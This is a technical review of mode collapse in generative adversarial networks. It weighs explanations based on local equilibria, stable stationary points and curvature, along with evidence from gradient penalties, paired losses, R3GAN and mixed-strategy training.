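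With the paired loss, the GAN escaped collapse after about 800 iterations, roughly three times faster than with the ordinary loss. Sun and colleagues had proved that the paired loss has no barrier around the collapsed state, but the discriminator loss still fell to the collapsed value, about 0.35, and stayed there briefly. Some of the delay can therefore occur without a barrier, and only the extra delay with the ordinary loss is evidence of one.

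Two variations support the hypothesis better. With hidden layers of five and three units, the ordinary GAN failed to recover both clusters within 5,000 iterations in two of five runs. In a failed run that Sun and colleagues plotted, the loss stayed at about 0.48. The paired loss recovered both clusters in all five runs, so the generator was large enough to produce them. With two thirds of the data in one cluster, the ordinary GAN ended collapsed with a loss of about 0.56, as the theory predicts. But these runs were too short to show whether the generator was permanently trapped or escaping very slowly. With some other settings, the loss never reached 0.48.

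### How a point can hold training without being a local equilibrium

At a local equilibrium, neither network can gain from a small change while the other stays fixed. Training changes both networks, so it can settle at a point where one of them could still gain by changing alone.

Whether small disturbances around a stationary point shrink depends on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, as in the Dirac-GAN. Huang and colleagues give a general test, in which a point where both gradients are zero is stable if every eigenvalue there has a negative real part and the steps are small enough.

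A game with two parameters shows the difference. The generator lowers, and the discriminator raises,

V(θ, φ) = −½θ² + 2θφ − φ²

by changing θ and φ respectively. Both gradients vanish at θ = φ = 0. If the discriminator stays at φ = 0, then V = −½θ², and the generator gains by moving in either direction. The point is therefore not a local equilibrium. If both players train at the same rate, however,

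dθ/dt = θ − 2φ

dφ/dt = 2θ − 2φ

and the eigenvalues are about −0.5 ± 1.32i. Their real part is negative, so the players spiral into the point. Whenever θ moves away from 0, φ moves after it and removes the gain.

If the discriminator always plays its best response, φ = θ, then V = ½θ², which is minimized at θ = 0. Stability also depends on the learning rates. If the discriminator learns less than half as fast as the generator, it responds too slowly and the players spiral outwards.

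Berard, Gidel and colleagues named this effect dynamic stability in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019). They compare it to a ball on a rotating saddle. Gravity pulls the ball off, but a fast enough rotation keeps it at the centre.

With the non-saturating loss, the game is no longer zero-sum, and training can move away from a local equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, a strict local equilibrium is always stable if the steps are small enough.

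### Good generators at saddle points

Berard and colleagues checked what kind of point GANs reach in practice. They trained GANs with the non-saturating loss and Wasserstein GANs with a gradient penalty on a mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. For the parameters that performed best, they computed the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian and of each player's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its loss with respect to its own parameters. At a stationary point, a negative Hessian eigenvalue means the player could lower its loss by changing its own parameters while the other network stays fixed.

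The generator always had such a direction, so it was at a saddle point of its loss, not a minimum. With the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was also at a saddle point of its loss. Even so, the generators trained on the mixture had learned its distribution, and those trained on images had good Inception Scores.

The Jacobian also had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts, so the networks rotate around the end point. To check this, Berard and colleagues measured the angle between the training gradient and the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. Along this line, the cosine of the angle switches sign around a point that only attracts, and rotation adds a bump to the cosine. They found both the sign switch and the bump on the image datasets. The rotation that Mescheder and colleagues derived for the Dirac-GAN also occurs in deep networks, but usually together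 with attraction.

The evidence that these points are not local equilibria is stronger than the evidence that they are stable. One clearly negative Hessian eigenvalue rules out a local equilibrium, but stability depends on every eigenvalue of the Jacobian, and Berard and colleagues computed only the largest ones. Even among those, some end points, including some reached with Adam, had unstable directions, yet the models there performed about as well as the others.

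Kodali and colleagues' definition allows each player to gain up to ε within a radius η. For any positive ε, every point of a continuous game satisfies this definition if η is small enough. For example, if the generator's loss curves downwards with curvature κ, a move of length η gains about κη²/2, which is less than ε for small η. The definition can therefore classify a trained GAN only if both η and ε are fixed beforehand.

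Farnia and Ozdaglar tested this more directly. They trained three kinds of GAN on MNIST and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator steps: a Wasserstein GAN with weight clipping, one with a gradient penalty, and a standard GAN with spectral normalisation, which limits the discriminator's slope. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. If the GANs had been at a local equilibrium, the generator's loss should not have fallen. In all six experiments it fell rapidly from the start, and the images lost their quality completely.

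None of these measurements was made on a collapsed GAN. But they undermine the idea that successful training ends at a good local equilibrium, and so also the assumption that a collapsed run must have ended at a bad one.

### Games with no equilibrium to reach

Farnia and Ozdaglar also explained why a good generator may have no equilibrium. The familiar equilibrium requires a generator that matches the data exactly, but they point out that the normalisation in practical generators prevents them from reproducing the training set.

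In one example, the data follow a Gaussian with standard deviation σ > 1, and the generator multiplies standard Gaussian noise by a matrix that cannot stretch it in any direction, then adds a shift. If the noise has as many dimensions as the data, the standard GAN with an unrestricted discriminator provably has no Nash equilibrium. The one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN has none either. A Wasserstein GAN based on squared distance, with a quadratic discriminator, does not even have a local equilibrium.

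The one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN shows the reason. The best generator is centred at 0 and has standard deviation 1, so it is narrower than the data. The optimal critic is f(x) = |x|, because the data lie further from the centre on average. Against this critic, a generator that shifts by a small amount u has the loss

−E|z + u| ≈ −0.80 − 0.40u²

so a shift in either direction helps. The best generator is at a saddle point of its loss, as in the GANs that Berard and colleagues measured. Once the generator shifts, the critic can adjust and remove the gain.

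If the data are instead narrower than anything the generator can produce, the optimal critic is −|x|. The generator's loss is then lowest at u = 0, and an equilibrium exists.

In this example, the narrow generator corresponds to low variety within a mode, and no equilibrium includes it. But the data have only one cluster, and the generator is narrow because its weights are limited. The example does not rule out an equilibrium in which a flexible generator covers only one of two clusters.

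Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a replacement, the proximal equilibrium. It is the Nash equilibrium of a game with the value function

V_λ(G, D) = max over D̃ of [V(G, D̃) − λ‖D̃ − D‖²]

In a proximal equilibrium, the discriminator may adjust from D to D̃ after the generator moves, but it incurs a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the distance between them. The optimal generator of a Wasserstein GAN provably gives such an equilibrium. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that very large values of λ recover the Nash equilibrium, where the discriminator stays fixed. As λ approaches 0, the equilibrium becomes a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the generator moves first and the discriminator adjusts without penalty.

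In the two-parameter game with φ = 0, the adjusted value is θ²(1/(1 + λ) − ½). It has a minimum at θ = 0, making the point a proximal equilibrium, only if λ, the penalty on changing the discriminator, is below 1. Kodali and colleagues' local equilibrium corresponds to the limit of large λ, where the discriminator is fixed, while Sun and colleagues' collapsed minima correspond to λ = 0, where it is always optimal.

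### Curvature during collapse

In *Combating Mode Collapse in GAN training*, Durall, Chatzimichailidis and colleagues (2020) measured GANs that collapsed. They trained non-saturating GANs on MNIST and three similar datasets, and tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalues of the generator and discriminator alongside the Inception Score.

The eigenvalues of the two networks rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.90. The Inception Score tended to rise while the eigenvalues fell, and it got worse when they grew. All the models started to collapse after about 25 epochs, roughly when the eigenvalues began to grow. On MNIST, the generator's samples had collapsed by epoch 160, and its full set of eigenvalues had spread widely.

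Durall and colleagues link collapse to convergence towards "sharp minima", where the loss curves steeply. Their measurements support this for the discriminator, whose minimum seemed to get sharper the longer training lasted. The generator was at a saddle point throughout, in both collapsed and healthy runs. Being at a saddle point therefore does not distinguish a collapsed generator from a good one, although the size of the Hessian eigenvalues might.

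They tested the link with a version of Adam that removes the part of each gradient that points along the directions of highest curvature. With it, the eigenvalues stayed stable, the generator did not collapse, and the mean Inception Score on MNIST rose from 4.30 to 7.14. This is evidence that high curvature contributes to collapse, though removing part of every gradient also changes training in other ways.

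High curvature could cause collapse even without a bad equilibrium. Gradient descent with step size h overshoots and diverges along any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/h, so growing curvature could push the networks out of a good region where they had been stable. Adam rescales its steps, so its threshold would not be exactly 2/h. Still, the timing in these runs fits a loss of stability at least as well as it fits settling into a bad state. Curvature is an imperfect measure, because rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature without changing what the network computes.

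Hessians also leave out how each network's gradient changes when the other network's parameters change, so they cannot show whether the collapsed state was stable. Berard and colleagues included those effects, but they studied GANs that worked well. Neither study shows whether a collapsed GAN is at a stable stationary point.

### The hypothesis with stable stationary points

The hypothesis can be saved by replacing "local equilibrium" with "stable stationary point". In this version, training returns collapsed networks to the same point after a small disturbance, even if one of them could lower its loss by changing while the other stays fixed. The saddle points that Berard, Durall and their colleagues found do not contradict this version.

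It also fits the theory of collapsed states better, because Sun and colleagues' collapsed minima need not be local equilibria. In the two-parameter game, training stays at a minimum of the generator's loss against an optimal discriminator if the discriminator learns fast enough. Becker and colleagues found stable collapsed states of this kind in their kernel model.

However, the revised hypothesis is weaker, because a local equilibrium depends only on the game, whereas stability also depends on the learning rates and the optimiser. The same pair of networks could therefore be stuck in one run and escape in another. The revised hypothesis is also harder to distinguish from cycling, because networks can circle a stable point for a long time before they settle.

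### A model in which total failure attracts

Bond and Doğan give an exact condition for a failed generator to attract training in their linear model. If the discriminator's directions are perpendicular to both the true features and the generator's directions, the average updates are zero however good the generator is. The equilibria therefore form a continuous manifold that runs from perfect recovery to total failure, where the generator's directions have no overlap with the true ones. To first order, training doesn't move the networks along this manifold. An equilibrium on it attracts training if the discriminator returns to the manifold after a small tilt.

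Suppose the generator has failed completely and learns more slowly than the discriminator. A small tilt of the discriminator towards a feature of strength λ then grows at the rate

τ_D (λ − τ_D ν), with ν = (η_T² + η_G²)/2

where τ_D is the discriminator's learning rate, and η_T and η_G are the noise variances of the real and generated data. The feature increases the tilt, while the random noise in the samples wears it away. Total failure attracts training exactly when every feature has a strength below τ_D ν, the lower limit of the learnable range. That limit is 0.1 when both noise variances are 1 and τ_D = 0.1.

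Training can also converge to a partial failure. With the same settings and a generator learning rate of 0.01, if the data have one feature of strength 1 and another of strength 0.05, a generator that has learned only the strong feature is at an attracting point. This is the model's closest analogue to a GAN that drops a minor mode. Training may also stop before the generator learns the strong feature exactly, because every point where the squared cosine between the generator's direction and the true one exceeds 0.9 is attracting.

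None of these points is a local equilibrium. With the discriminator fixed, the generator could lower its loss by tilting towards the discriminator's directions, even at perfect recovery. At total failure, the discriminator could also gain by tilting towards any true feature, however weak. A failed generator can therefore be at a stable stationary point but never at a local equilibrium, so the two versions of the hypothesis differ in this model.

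The condition is local, so it does not determine how often training from a random start fails. Bond and Doğan's experiments on MNIST did not reach these points within 120,000 iterations. In the runs whose generators came closest to the reference directions, the generator's and discriminator's directions still overlapped by 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the overlap on the manifold is 0.

### Using the discriminator as a classifier

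For GANs that generate images of a requested class, *UCD* proposes a measure of how close they are to the Nash equilibrium. The discriminator of such a GAN receives an image and a class label, and the optimal discriminator outputs the usual p_data / (p_data + p_gen), using the densities for that class.

For a real image, the discriminator's output should be positive with the correct label and zero with a wrong one, because p_data is zero for wrong labels. Near the equilibrium, the correct label should therefore score highest, and the share of real images for which it does measures how close the GAN is to equilibrium.

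On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, the discriminator of a strong recent GAN ranked the correct label in its top three for only about 10% of images and in its top ten for about 20%. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.3% and 1%. The paper concludes that such GANs are far from equilibrium.

That conclusion assumes that the formula gives zero for a wrong label, but this holds only if the generator sometimes produces that image under that label. At the equilibrium it never does, so the formula becomes 0/0 and doesn't constrain the score. The ordinary GAN loss doesn't constrain it either, because it never pairs a real image with a wrong label. A perfect GAN could therefore classify badly. The proposed remedy also trains the discriminator to classify images, which directly raises the measured accuracy.

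The remedy improved the images, with an FID of 1.47, but the accuracy is an unreliable measure of equilibrium and does not show whether the networks have stopped changing.

### Collapse without an adversary

A stable collapsed state does not require two players. Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues demonstrate this in *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026). They studied continuous normalising flows, which turn noise into data by moving each point along the solution of a differential equation. Their simplest version is linear:

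dx/dt = Wx, from t = 0 to t = 1

Training adjusts the matrix W to minimise the reverse KL between the flow's output and the data. Since there is only one loss, a local equilibrium and a stable stationary point are largely the same thing, a local minimum.

A linear flow cannot split one cluster into several, so Brandon and colleagues started from a mixture with as many equally likely Gaussians as the data. A rotation could move each starting cluster onto its own target, so the model could fit the data exactly. Yet the number of modes it covered varied with the random initial weights. In the collapsed runs, the flow moved two starting clusters closer together and sent both to the same target.

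During training, the flow first compressed the clusters without rotating them, which reduced the loss but moved none of them towards a target. It then rotated them quickly and ended in either a collapsed or a complete solution. Brandon and colleagues showed that the compressed state is a saddle point, where small changes in the weights determined which outcome followed. The collapsed solutions are fixed points, so training that reaches one stays there.

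Flows with more collapsed modes also had a weight matrix W of lower effective rank. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the matrix acts, and each correctly moved cluster adds two to it because it needs its own rotation. Brandon and colleagues suggest that low rank early in training could serve as a warning of collapse.

Collapse at a stable point can therefore come from the loss and the model alone. The loss matters a great deal. Flow matching, which trains a flow by regression on the velocities that carry noise to data, produced no stable collapsed states in linear models with equally likely modes, even as the number of modes grew.

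When the modes had unequal shares of the data, flow matching still produced what Brandon and colleagues call effective collapse. The model learned the modes one after another, with a plateau in the loss before each. In a two-layer linear model, the time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its share of the data, so a mode with 1% takes about 90 times as long as one with 90%. A nonlinear network was less sensitive to these shares, taking about 2.7 times as long to learn the smallest mode when it had 4% of the data as when it had 16%. If training stops too early, the small modes are missing even though the model was not stuck in a stable state.

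## What gradient penalties and paired losses do to mode coverage

Every remedy for mode collapse is also a test of the explanation behind it. If the explanation is correct, a change to training that removes only the supposed cause should make the generator cover more modes. But most remedies also make training more stable, which tends to improve every score, whatever caused the collapse.

### The DRAGAN penalty

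Kodali and colleagues had seen sharp discriminator gradients around some real points during collapse. They reasoned that a steep score near a real point encourages the generator to send many noise vectors there, and that limiting the slope should therefore keep the game away from bad equilibria. Their first idea was to add this term to the discriminator's loss:

λ · E[‖∇D(x + δ)‖²]

Here x is a real image, δ is a little random noise added to its pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In their toy GAN, limiting the slope in this way made training on MNIST stable and reduced the collapse. If the penalty was too strong, however, the discriminator could give a real image and its noisy copy the same score. They considered penalising only slopes above a threshold, and for practical reasons settled on

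λ · E[(‖∇D(x + δ)‖ − k)²]

with k = 1 and λ about 10. They called the method DRAGAN.

This last version does not quite follow from the reasoning, because it penalises a slope of 0 as heavily as a slope of 2. At the ideal solution, D is ½ everywhere and its slope is 0, so the penalty works against it. Kodali and colleagues defended this version by arguing that a noisy copy of an image is no longer realistic, so the discriminator should score the two differently. The pull towards a slope of 1 also explains why DRAGAN does not settle on the Dirac-GAN.

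The Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) uses the same formula at points on straight lines between randomly chosen real and generated samples. Its designers justified this with a proof that the optimal critic has a slope of 1 on such lines. Kodali and colleagues pointed out that the proof covers only pairs that the optimal transport plan matches, not random pairs. They argued that WGAN-GP works because it keeps the discriminator's slope small around the data.

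### What DRAGAN's scores show

On CIFAR-10 with the DCGAN architecture, DRAGAN did not beat the ordinary GAN. With equal numbers of discriminator steps, the ordinary GAN reached an Inception Score of 6.99 and DRAGAN 6.90. When Kodali and colleagues trained both for only as many generator steps as the Wasserstein GANs, the ordinary GAN scored 6.3 and DRAGAN 6.11, compared with 5.99 for WGAN-GP and 3.25 for the original Wasserstein GAN. Researchers had designed DCGAN to work with ordinary training, so there was probably little mode collapse for the penalty to fix.

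Kodali and colleagues therefore also tested untuned networks. They drew 100 random pairs of generator and discriminator from three families (convolutional networks like DCGAN, residual networks and fully connected networks) and trained each pair on CIFAR-10 with each method.

| Method | Mean final Inception Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 2.91 | 1.44 |
| WGAN-GP | 3.49 | 1.30 |
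| DRAGAN | 3.70 | 1.71 |

If the runs are independent, DRAGAN leads the ordinary GAN by about 3.5 standard errors, but leads WGAN-GP by only about one. Two of the authors also compared the score curves of DRAGAN and the ordinary GAN on another 50 pairs, without knowing which was which, and divided five points per pair according to stability. DRAGAN received 157.5 points and the ordinary GAN 92.5.

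This is good evidence that the penalty makes training more robust, but we can't tell from the Inception Score whether it does so by preventing mode collapse. Suppose the classifier recognises ten equally common classes. A generator that makes perfect images of only five classes scores 5. A generator that covers all ten also scores 5 if the classifier is evenly split between two classes on every image. A low average over 100 difficult pairs could therefore come from lost classes or from generators that never learned to produce recognisable images.

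Kodali and colleagues trained on a ring of eight Gaussians, where the modes can be counted, but compared only DRAGAN and WGAN-GP on it. Both approximately recovered the ring. WGAN-GP's critic looked over-constrained, while DRAGAN's discriminator was more flexible.

### Penalties outside the theories that motivated them

WGAN-GP's penalty came from the theory of the Wasserstein distance, and DRAGAN's from the idea of bad local equilibria. Fedus and colleagues added each penalty to the non-saturating GAN, although neither was designed for it. They used the synthetic lines, a coloured version of MNIST, celebrity faces and CIFAR-10, and trained every model with 27 combinations of learning rates and noise dimensions.

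Both penalties made the non-saturating GAN less sensitive to its settings and raised its Inception Scores on CIFAR-10, for the best settings and across the whole sweep. Some runs collapsed severely without a penalty. Either penalty made collapse rarer, but each penalized version still collapsed on one of the three datasets. Neither penalty was clearly better, and using both at once did not improve on using one.

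For the faces, Fedus and colleagues also compared the similarity of pairs of generated images with that of pairs of real test images. With most settings, the non-saturating GANs' images varied less than the real faces, even with a penalty. WGAN-GP's images varied more than the real faces with most settings, but partly because some runs failed to produce faces at all.

A penalty derived from the Wasserstein distance thus improves a GAN that does not use that distance, so the penalty's success is not evidence for the Wasserstein explanation of mode collapse. Likewise, DRAGAN's success is not evidence for the explanation behind its penalty. If two penalties with unrelated justifications work about equally well, the likely cause is that both limit the discriminator's slope. Such a limit would help under almost every explanation of mode collapse. It weakens the pull of individual real points,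 can damp cycling, and stops the discriminator from becoming perfect and losing its useful slope.

### Paired losses on images

Changing the loss gives a more specific test of the local-equilibrium explanation. Sun and colleagues proved that collapsed generators are local minima of separable losses but not of the paired loss (RpGAN). They predicted that the paired loss's advantage would be largest with narrow networks, unbalanced data and poor initialization.

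Sun and colleagues first compared the losses with an ordinary convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, the paired loss had a better FID than the separable loss, 33.79 against 49.13. On STL-10, the separable loss did better, 50.38 against 52.54. Limiting the discriminator's slope with spectral normalisation reduced the gap to 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 on STL-10, which they suspect is because it smooths the loss landscape. At normal width, spectral normalisation gave most of the benefit of pairing.

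They then cut the number of channels in both networks to a half and a quarter. The table shows the FID of the separable loss minus that of the paired loss on CIFAR-10, so a positive number means the paired loss did better.

| Loss | Architecture | Full width | Half width | Quarter width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (standard GAN) | Convolutional | 0.91 | 1.16 | 7.26 |
| Logistic (standard GAN) | Residual | 0.82 | 1.51 | 13.94 |
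| Hinge | Residual | 2.20 | 6.11 | 8.10 |
| Least squares | Convolutional | −1.85 | 3.49 | 5.77 |

The paired loss's advantage grows as the networks get narrower, as Sun and colleagues predicted. They repeated the logistic runs on residual networks with at least three random seeds. At full width, the two losses had nearly equal FIDs of 20.06 and 19.79. At quarter width, the separable loss averaged 44.39 with a standard deviation of 4.38, and the paired loss averaged 31.40 with a standard deviation of 0.78. We would expect the separable loss's larger spread if some runs get stuck in a bad basin and others miss it.

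The hinge loss fits this explanation less well. In the model with an optimal discriminator, the separable hinge loss has no barriers around collapsed states, so pairing should have had little to remove. Yet pairing improved results with the hinge loss at every width. The least-squares loss has barriers, but pairing made its results worse at full width. Real discriminators are not optimal, so these results do not refute the landscape theory, but they suggest that pairing also helps in some other way. FID cannot show whether it does, because it combines quality and variety in one score.

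Sun and colleagues came closer to measuring mode dropping with a subset of MNIST that contained only fives and sevens. When the two digits were equally common, both losses produced them in roughly equal numbers. When sevens were four or five times as common, the separable loss produced only sevens, while the paired loss produced 13 fives in 64 samples, about the right share. Pairing clearly recovered a lost mode here, but the reverse-KL argument also explains why the separable loss failed. If fives make up 20% of the data and the generator drops them, the softened reverse KL rises to only 0.07, compared with 0.26 when half the data are missing, so learning the fives would lower it only slightly.

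To create unlucky starting points, they combined a generator from a successful run with a discriminator from a collapsed run of the same loss, then resumed training. From these starting points, the paired loss reached an FID at least 30 points lower on MNIST, and on a mixture of five Gaussians it did better at every learning rate over 50 repetitions. However, the procedure required collapsed runs of the paired loss too, so some of its runs collapsed even though its landscape has no bad basins.

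Sun and colleagues also averaged the generator's weights over training, a common way to reduce the effects of cycling. Averaging improved results with both losses and left the gap between them about the same, which fits their view that cycling and bad basins are separate problems.

### R3GAN: stability and coverage tested separately

Both kinds of remedy come together in R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues presented in January 2025. It combines the paired loss with two gradient penalties:

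R₁ = (γ/2) · E_data[‖∇D(x)‖²]

R₂ = (γ/2) · E_gen[‖∇D(x)‖²]

In these formulas, D is the discriminator's raw score and γ sets the penalty's strength. R₁ penalises the discriminator's slope at real samples, and R₂ penalises it at generated ones. Both push the slope toward zero, so unlike the DRAGAN penalty, they are consistent with the ideal solution, where the discriminator is flat.

The paired loss needs such a penalty because a good landscape does not guarantee convergence. Huang and colleagues showed this by putting the paired loss into the Dirac-GAN, where it differs from the ordinary loss only by a constant. The gradients are identical, so the two parameters circle the solution just as before. With either penalty, the eigenvalues at the solution become

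−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

For the logistic loss, f′(0) = ½, so γ = 0.2 gives eigenvalues of −0.1 ± 0.49i. Their negative real part makes training spiral inward instead of circling. Huang and colleagues proved more generally that the paired loss with R₁ or R₂ converges if training starts close enough to a solution where the generator matches the data. The proof does not cover training that starts far from such a solution, as real training does.

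To test the combination from a random start, they trained small residual networks without normalisation layers on the 1,000 modes of Stacked MNIST.

| Loss | Penalties | Modes covered | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Separable | R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired | R₁ only | training diverged | – |
| Separable | R₁ only | training diverged | – |

With R₁ alone, training diverged early under both losses, and for the paired loss no value of γ between 0.1 and 100 prevented this. The discriminator's gradient exploded at the generated samples, where R₁ has little influence. This weakens Kodali and colleagues' argument that a penalty around real data is enough, although their penalty has a different form and they used other networks.

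With both penalties, both losses trained stably, but the separable loss missed 307 of the 1000 modes. Its generator also spread samples unevenly over the 693 modes it covered. An even spread over those modes would give a reverse KL of log(1000/693), or 0.37. The measured value was 0.927, which matches an even spread over about 396 modes. The paired loss's reverse KL matches an even spread over about 925.

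This is the clearest published separation of stability from coverage, because the two runs differ only in the loss. Instability cannot explain the 307 missing modes. Disjoint supports are also a doubtful explanation, because the run with the separable loss used both R₁ and R₂ and still dropped modes. Huang and colleagues cite a result that, for the standard GAN, these penalties approximate adding Gaussian noise to the real and generated data, which Arjovsky and Bottou had proposed as a remedy for disjoint supports.

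The result agrees with the landscape theorems, but it does not prove that the separable run was stuck behind a barrier. Pairing changes how much a missing mode raises the loss as well as the route to recovering it. Suppose a generator reproduces a fraction r of equally likely modes perfectly and the discriminator is optimal. The paired loss is then (1 − r) log 2 above its minimum, while the separable loss, on the scale Sun and colleagues used, exceeds its minimum by the JSD. At r = 0.693 these are 0.21 and 0.12, so the paired loss penalises the missing modes almost twice as heavily. A run with the separable loss might drop modes because keeping them lowers the loss by less. The optimal discriminator is equally flat across the covered modes under both losses, so neither theory fully explains how the generator finds the missing modes. The table also gives only one result per loss, and mode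 counts on Stacked MNIST vary a great deal with network size.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the small networks with their final architecture, which covered all 1,000 modes with a reverse KL of 0.029. Even a perfect generator would score about 0.02 with 26,000 samples, because random samples never fall exactly evenly. They list StyleGAN2 at 940 modes and 0.42, and WGAN-GP at 959 modes and 0.73. Another model in their list covers all 1,000 modes but has a reverse KL of 1.49, so a model can cover every mode and still distribute its samples very unevenly.

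The new loss improved FID less than the new networks did. Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2 on a standard set of 256 × 256 face photographs and removed its special features, which raised the FID from 7.52 to 12.46. Their loss lowered it to 11.65, and modern network blocks then lowered it to 7.05. After full training, the resulting model, R3GAN, had a recall of 0.49, compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, its recall was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 or so that many diffusion models reach. On CIFAR-10, the older StyleGAN-XL had a lower FID than R3GAN but also a lower recall, 0.47 compared with 0.57. Huang and colleagues did not test larger ImageNet images or text-to-image generation.

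### Later uses of the paired loss

Newer GANs have adopted the R3GAN recipe. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) uses the paired loss and reduces the compute needed for both penalties by comparing the discriminator's score on an image with its score on a slightly noisy copy. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) chooses the paired loss partly for its better loss landscape. It adds a term to keep all the scores from drifting up or down together without limit, which can happen because the paired loss depends only on differences between scores. These papers show that the recipe trains well at larger scale, but their use of it is not a test of mode coverage.

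*Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) found relativistic GANs generally more unstable than Wasserstein GANs. On MNIST, a DCGAN with a relativistic loss had a mean FID of 101.8 with a standard deviation of 184.3, so some runs must have failed badly while others did well. These runs had no gradient penalty, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that paired losses need one, but light gradient regularisation did not help on MNIST. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from adapting R3GAN to fill gaps in time series. The adapted generator also minimises the error on the missing values, so it has much less freedom to drop modes than one that generates images from noise.

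### Variety within the modes

Lin and colleagues, who proposed pairing regularization in 2026, raised a more relevant objection to R3GAN. They trained it on two-dimensional toy data and found that it still mapped many noise vectors to nearly the same output. They show this in plots and give no scores for R3GAN, and their networks had only two hidden layers. The finding is still plausible because the landscape theorems concern which data points the generator reaches, and a generator can cover every mode while its outputs cluster within each one.

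Their remedy has a confusingly similar name but works differently. The paired loss compares a real sample with a generated one, whereas pairing regularization links each generated sample to the noise vector that produced it. An extra network receives a batch of B generated samples and their noise vectors and gives each combination a score ℓᵢⱼ. The generator and the extra network together minimise

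−(1/B) Σᵢ log [exp(ℓᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓᵢⱼ)]

which is low when the network can tell which noise vector produced which sample. If all the samples are identical, it can only guess, and the loss cannot fall below log B. The generator therefore has a direct reason to make its outputs distinguishable.

On a small two-dimensional Gaussian mixture, the regularizer and a gradient penalty did different jobs. The table shows recall and the stricter coverage measure.

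| Training | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 0.184 | 0.083 |
| With R₁ | 0.267 | 0.283 |
| With pairing regularization | 0.494 | 0.483 |
| With both | 0.957 | 0.861 |

Lin and colleagues report that R₁ alone reached every mode but left the samples tightly bunched, while pairing regularization alone spread them out but missed a mode. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, pairing regularization raised StyleGAN2's coverage from 0.637 to 0.731, while recall stayed at about 0.42. With augmentation, which shows the discriminator randomly altered images, coverage was 0.780 without the regularizer and 0.784 with it. The regularizer therefore has little practical benefit in a well-tuned set-up.

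Kodali and colleagues defined mode collapse as many noise vectors mapping to one output. The paired loss removes the bad basins in Sun and colleagues' theory, but the best evidence for it concerns mode dropping. Evidence that the loss reduces mode dropping therefore does not confirm that bad local equilibria cause many-to-one mapping.

### Mixtures of networks

*Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* removes bad local equilibria by letting each player choose a mixed strategy, which is a set of networks with a probability for each. Computers store weights with finite precision, so the number of possible networks is finite, though enormous. The players' payoffs are linear in the probabilities.

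Every local equilibrium of this game is also a global one. If a new generator would do better than the current mixture, using it with a tiny probability ε improves the result in proportion to ε. In the example with two distant clusters, the mixture can add a generator that already produces the missing cluster and use it 1% of the time, so no samples have to cross the gap.

The training method starts with one generator and one discriminator. In each round it trains a new generator against the current mixture of discriminators and a new discriminator against the current mixture of generators. It then records how every generator does against every discriminator and computes the equilibrium probabilities by linear programming. Training stops when neither new network improves on the current mixture. The convergence proof is relative to the search for new networks, so if gradient descent cannot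 find a better generator, the method stops even if one exists. The search can therefore still get stuck in bad local optima.

The experiments used two-dimensional mixtures of 9 and 16 Gaussians. Ordinary GANs missed some modes, but the mixed strategies missed none. On one task, the mixed strategies needed 1,463 parameters in total, compared with 7,653 for the ordinary GAN. Newly trained opponents gained almost nothing against the mixed strategies, while even small ones could exploit the ordinary GAN. But the mixed strategies covered many modes only partly, because the best reply to a fixed set of discriminators is still a single point. Lowering the generator's learning rate filled the modes better but also put some samples outside them.

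The local-equilibrium hypothesis predicts these results, but so do rival explanations. Several generators can cover separate clusters without a continuous path between them, which a single generator with connected output cannot do. The stored discriminators counter cycling by keeping a generator from returning to a mode it has already overfilled. A rival method with several generators and ordinary gradient training missed only one mode in one of the tasks, so much of the improvement may come from having more than one generator. The paper has no image experiments, and the mixtures that Arora and colleagues trained on faces produced duplicates about as often as a single DCGAN.

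## Measurements that would tell the explanations apart

Most remedies, like the mixtures of networks, change several things at once, so they are weak tests of an explanation. Collapsed runs allow a more direct test, because the explanations lead to different predictions about how the discriminator scores the generator's samples, whether the covered modes stay the same, and how training responds to a disturbance or a single change.

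### The optimal discriminator for a collapsed generator

Suppose the data have many equally likely, well-separated modes, and the generator reproduces a fraction r of them with exactly the right shape. It packs all its probability into those modes, so p_gen = p_data/r there and 0 elsewhere. On every generated sample, the optimal discriminator outputs

D* = p_data / (p_data + p_data/r) = r/(1 + r)

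It outputs 1 on real samples from the missing modes. To get the JSD, we average the logarithms. A share r of the real data lies in covered modes and contributes log(r/(1 + r)), while the rest contributes log 1 = 0. Every generated sample contributes log(1 − D*) = log(1/(1 + r)). Therefore

JSD = log 2 + ½[r log(r/(1 + r)) + log(1/(1 + r))]

If the real and generated distributions have disjoint supports, the optimal discriminator outputs 0 on generated samples and the JSD is log 2, or about 0.693, no matter how many modes the samples are near.

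| Generator | D* on generated samples | Raw score | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers half of the modes | 1/3 | −0.69 | 0.216 |
| Covers one mode in 8 | 1/9 | −2.08 | 0.497 |
| Covers one mode in 100 | 0.0099 | −4.61 | 0.665 |
| Covers one mode in 1,000 | 0.0010 | −6.91 | 0.689 |
| Disjoint supports | 0 | minus infinity | 0.693 |

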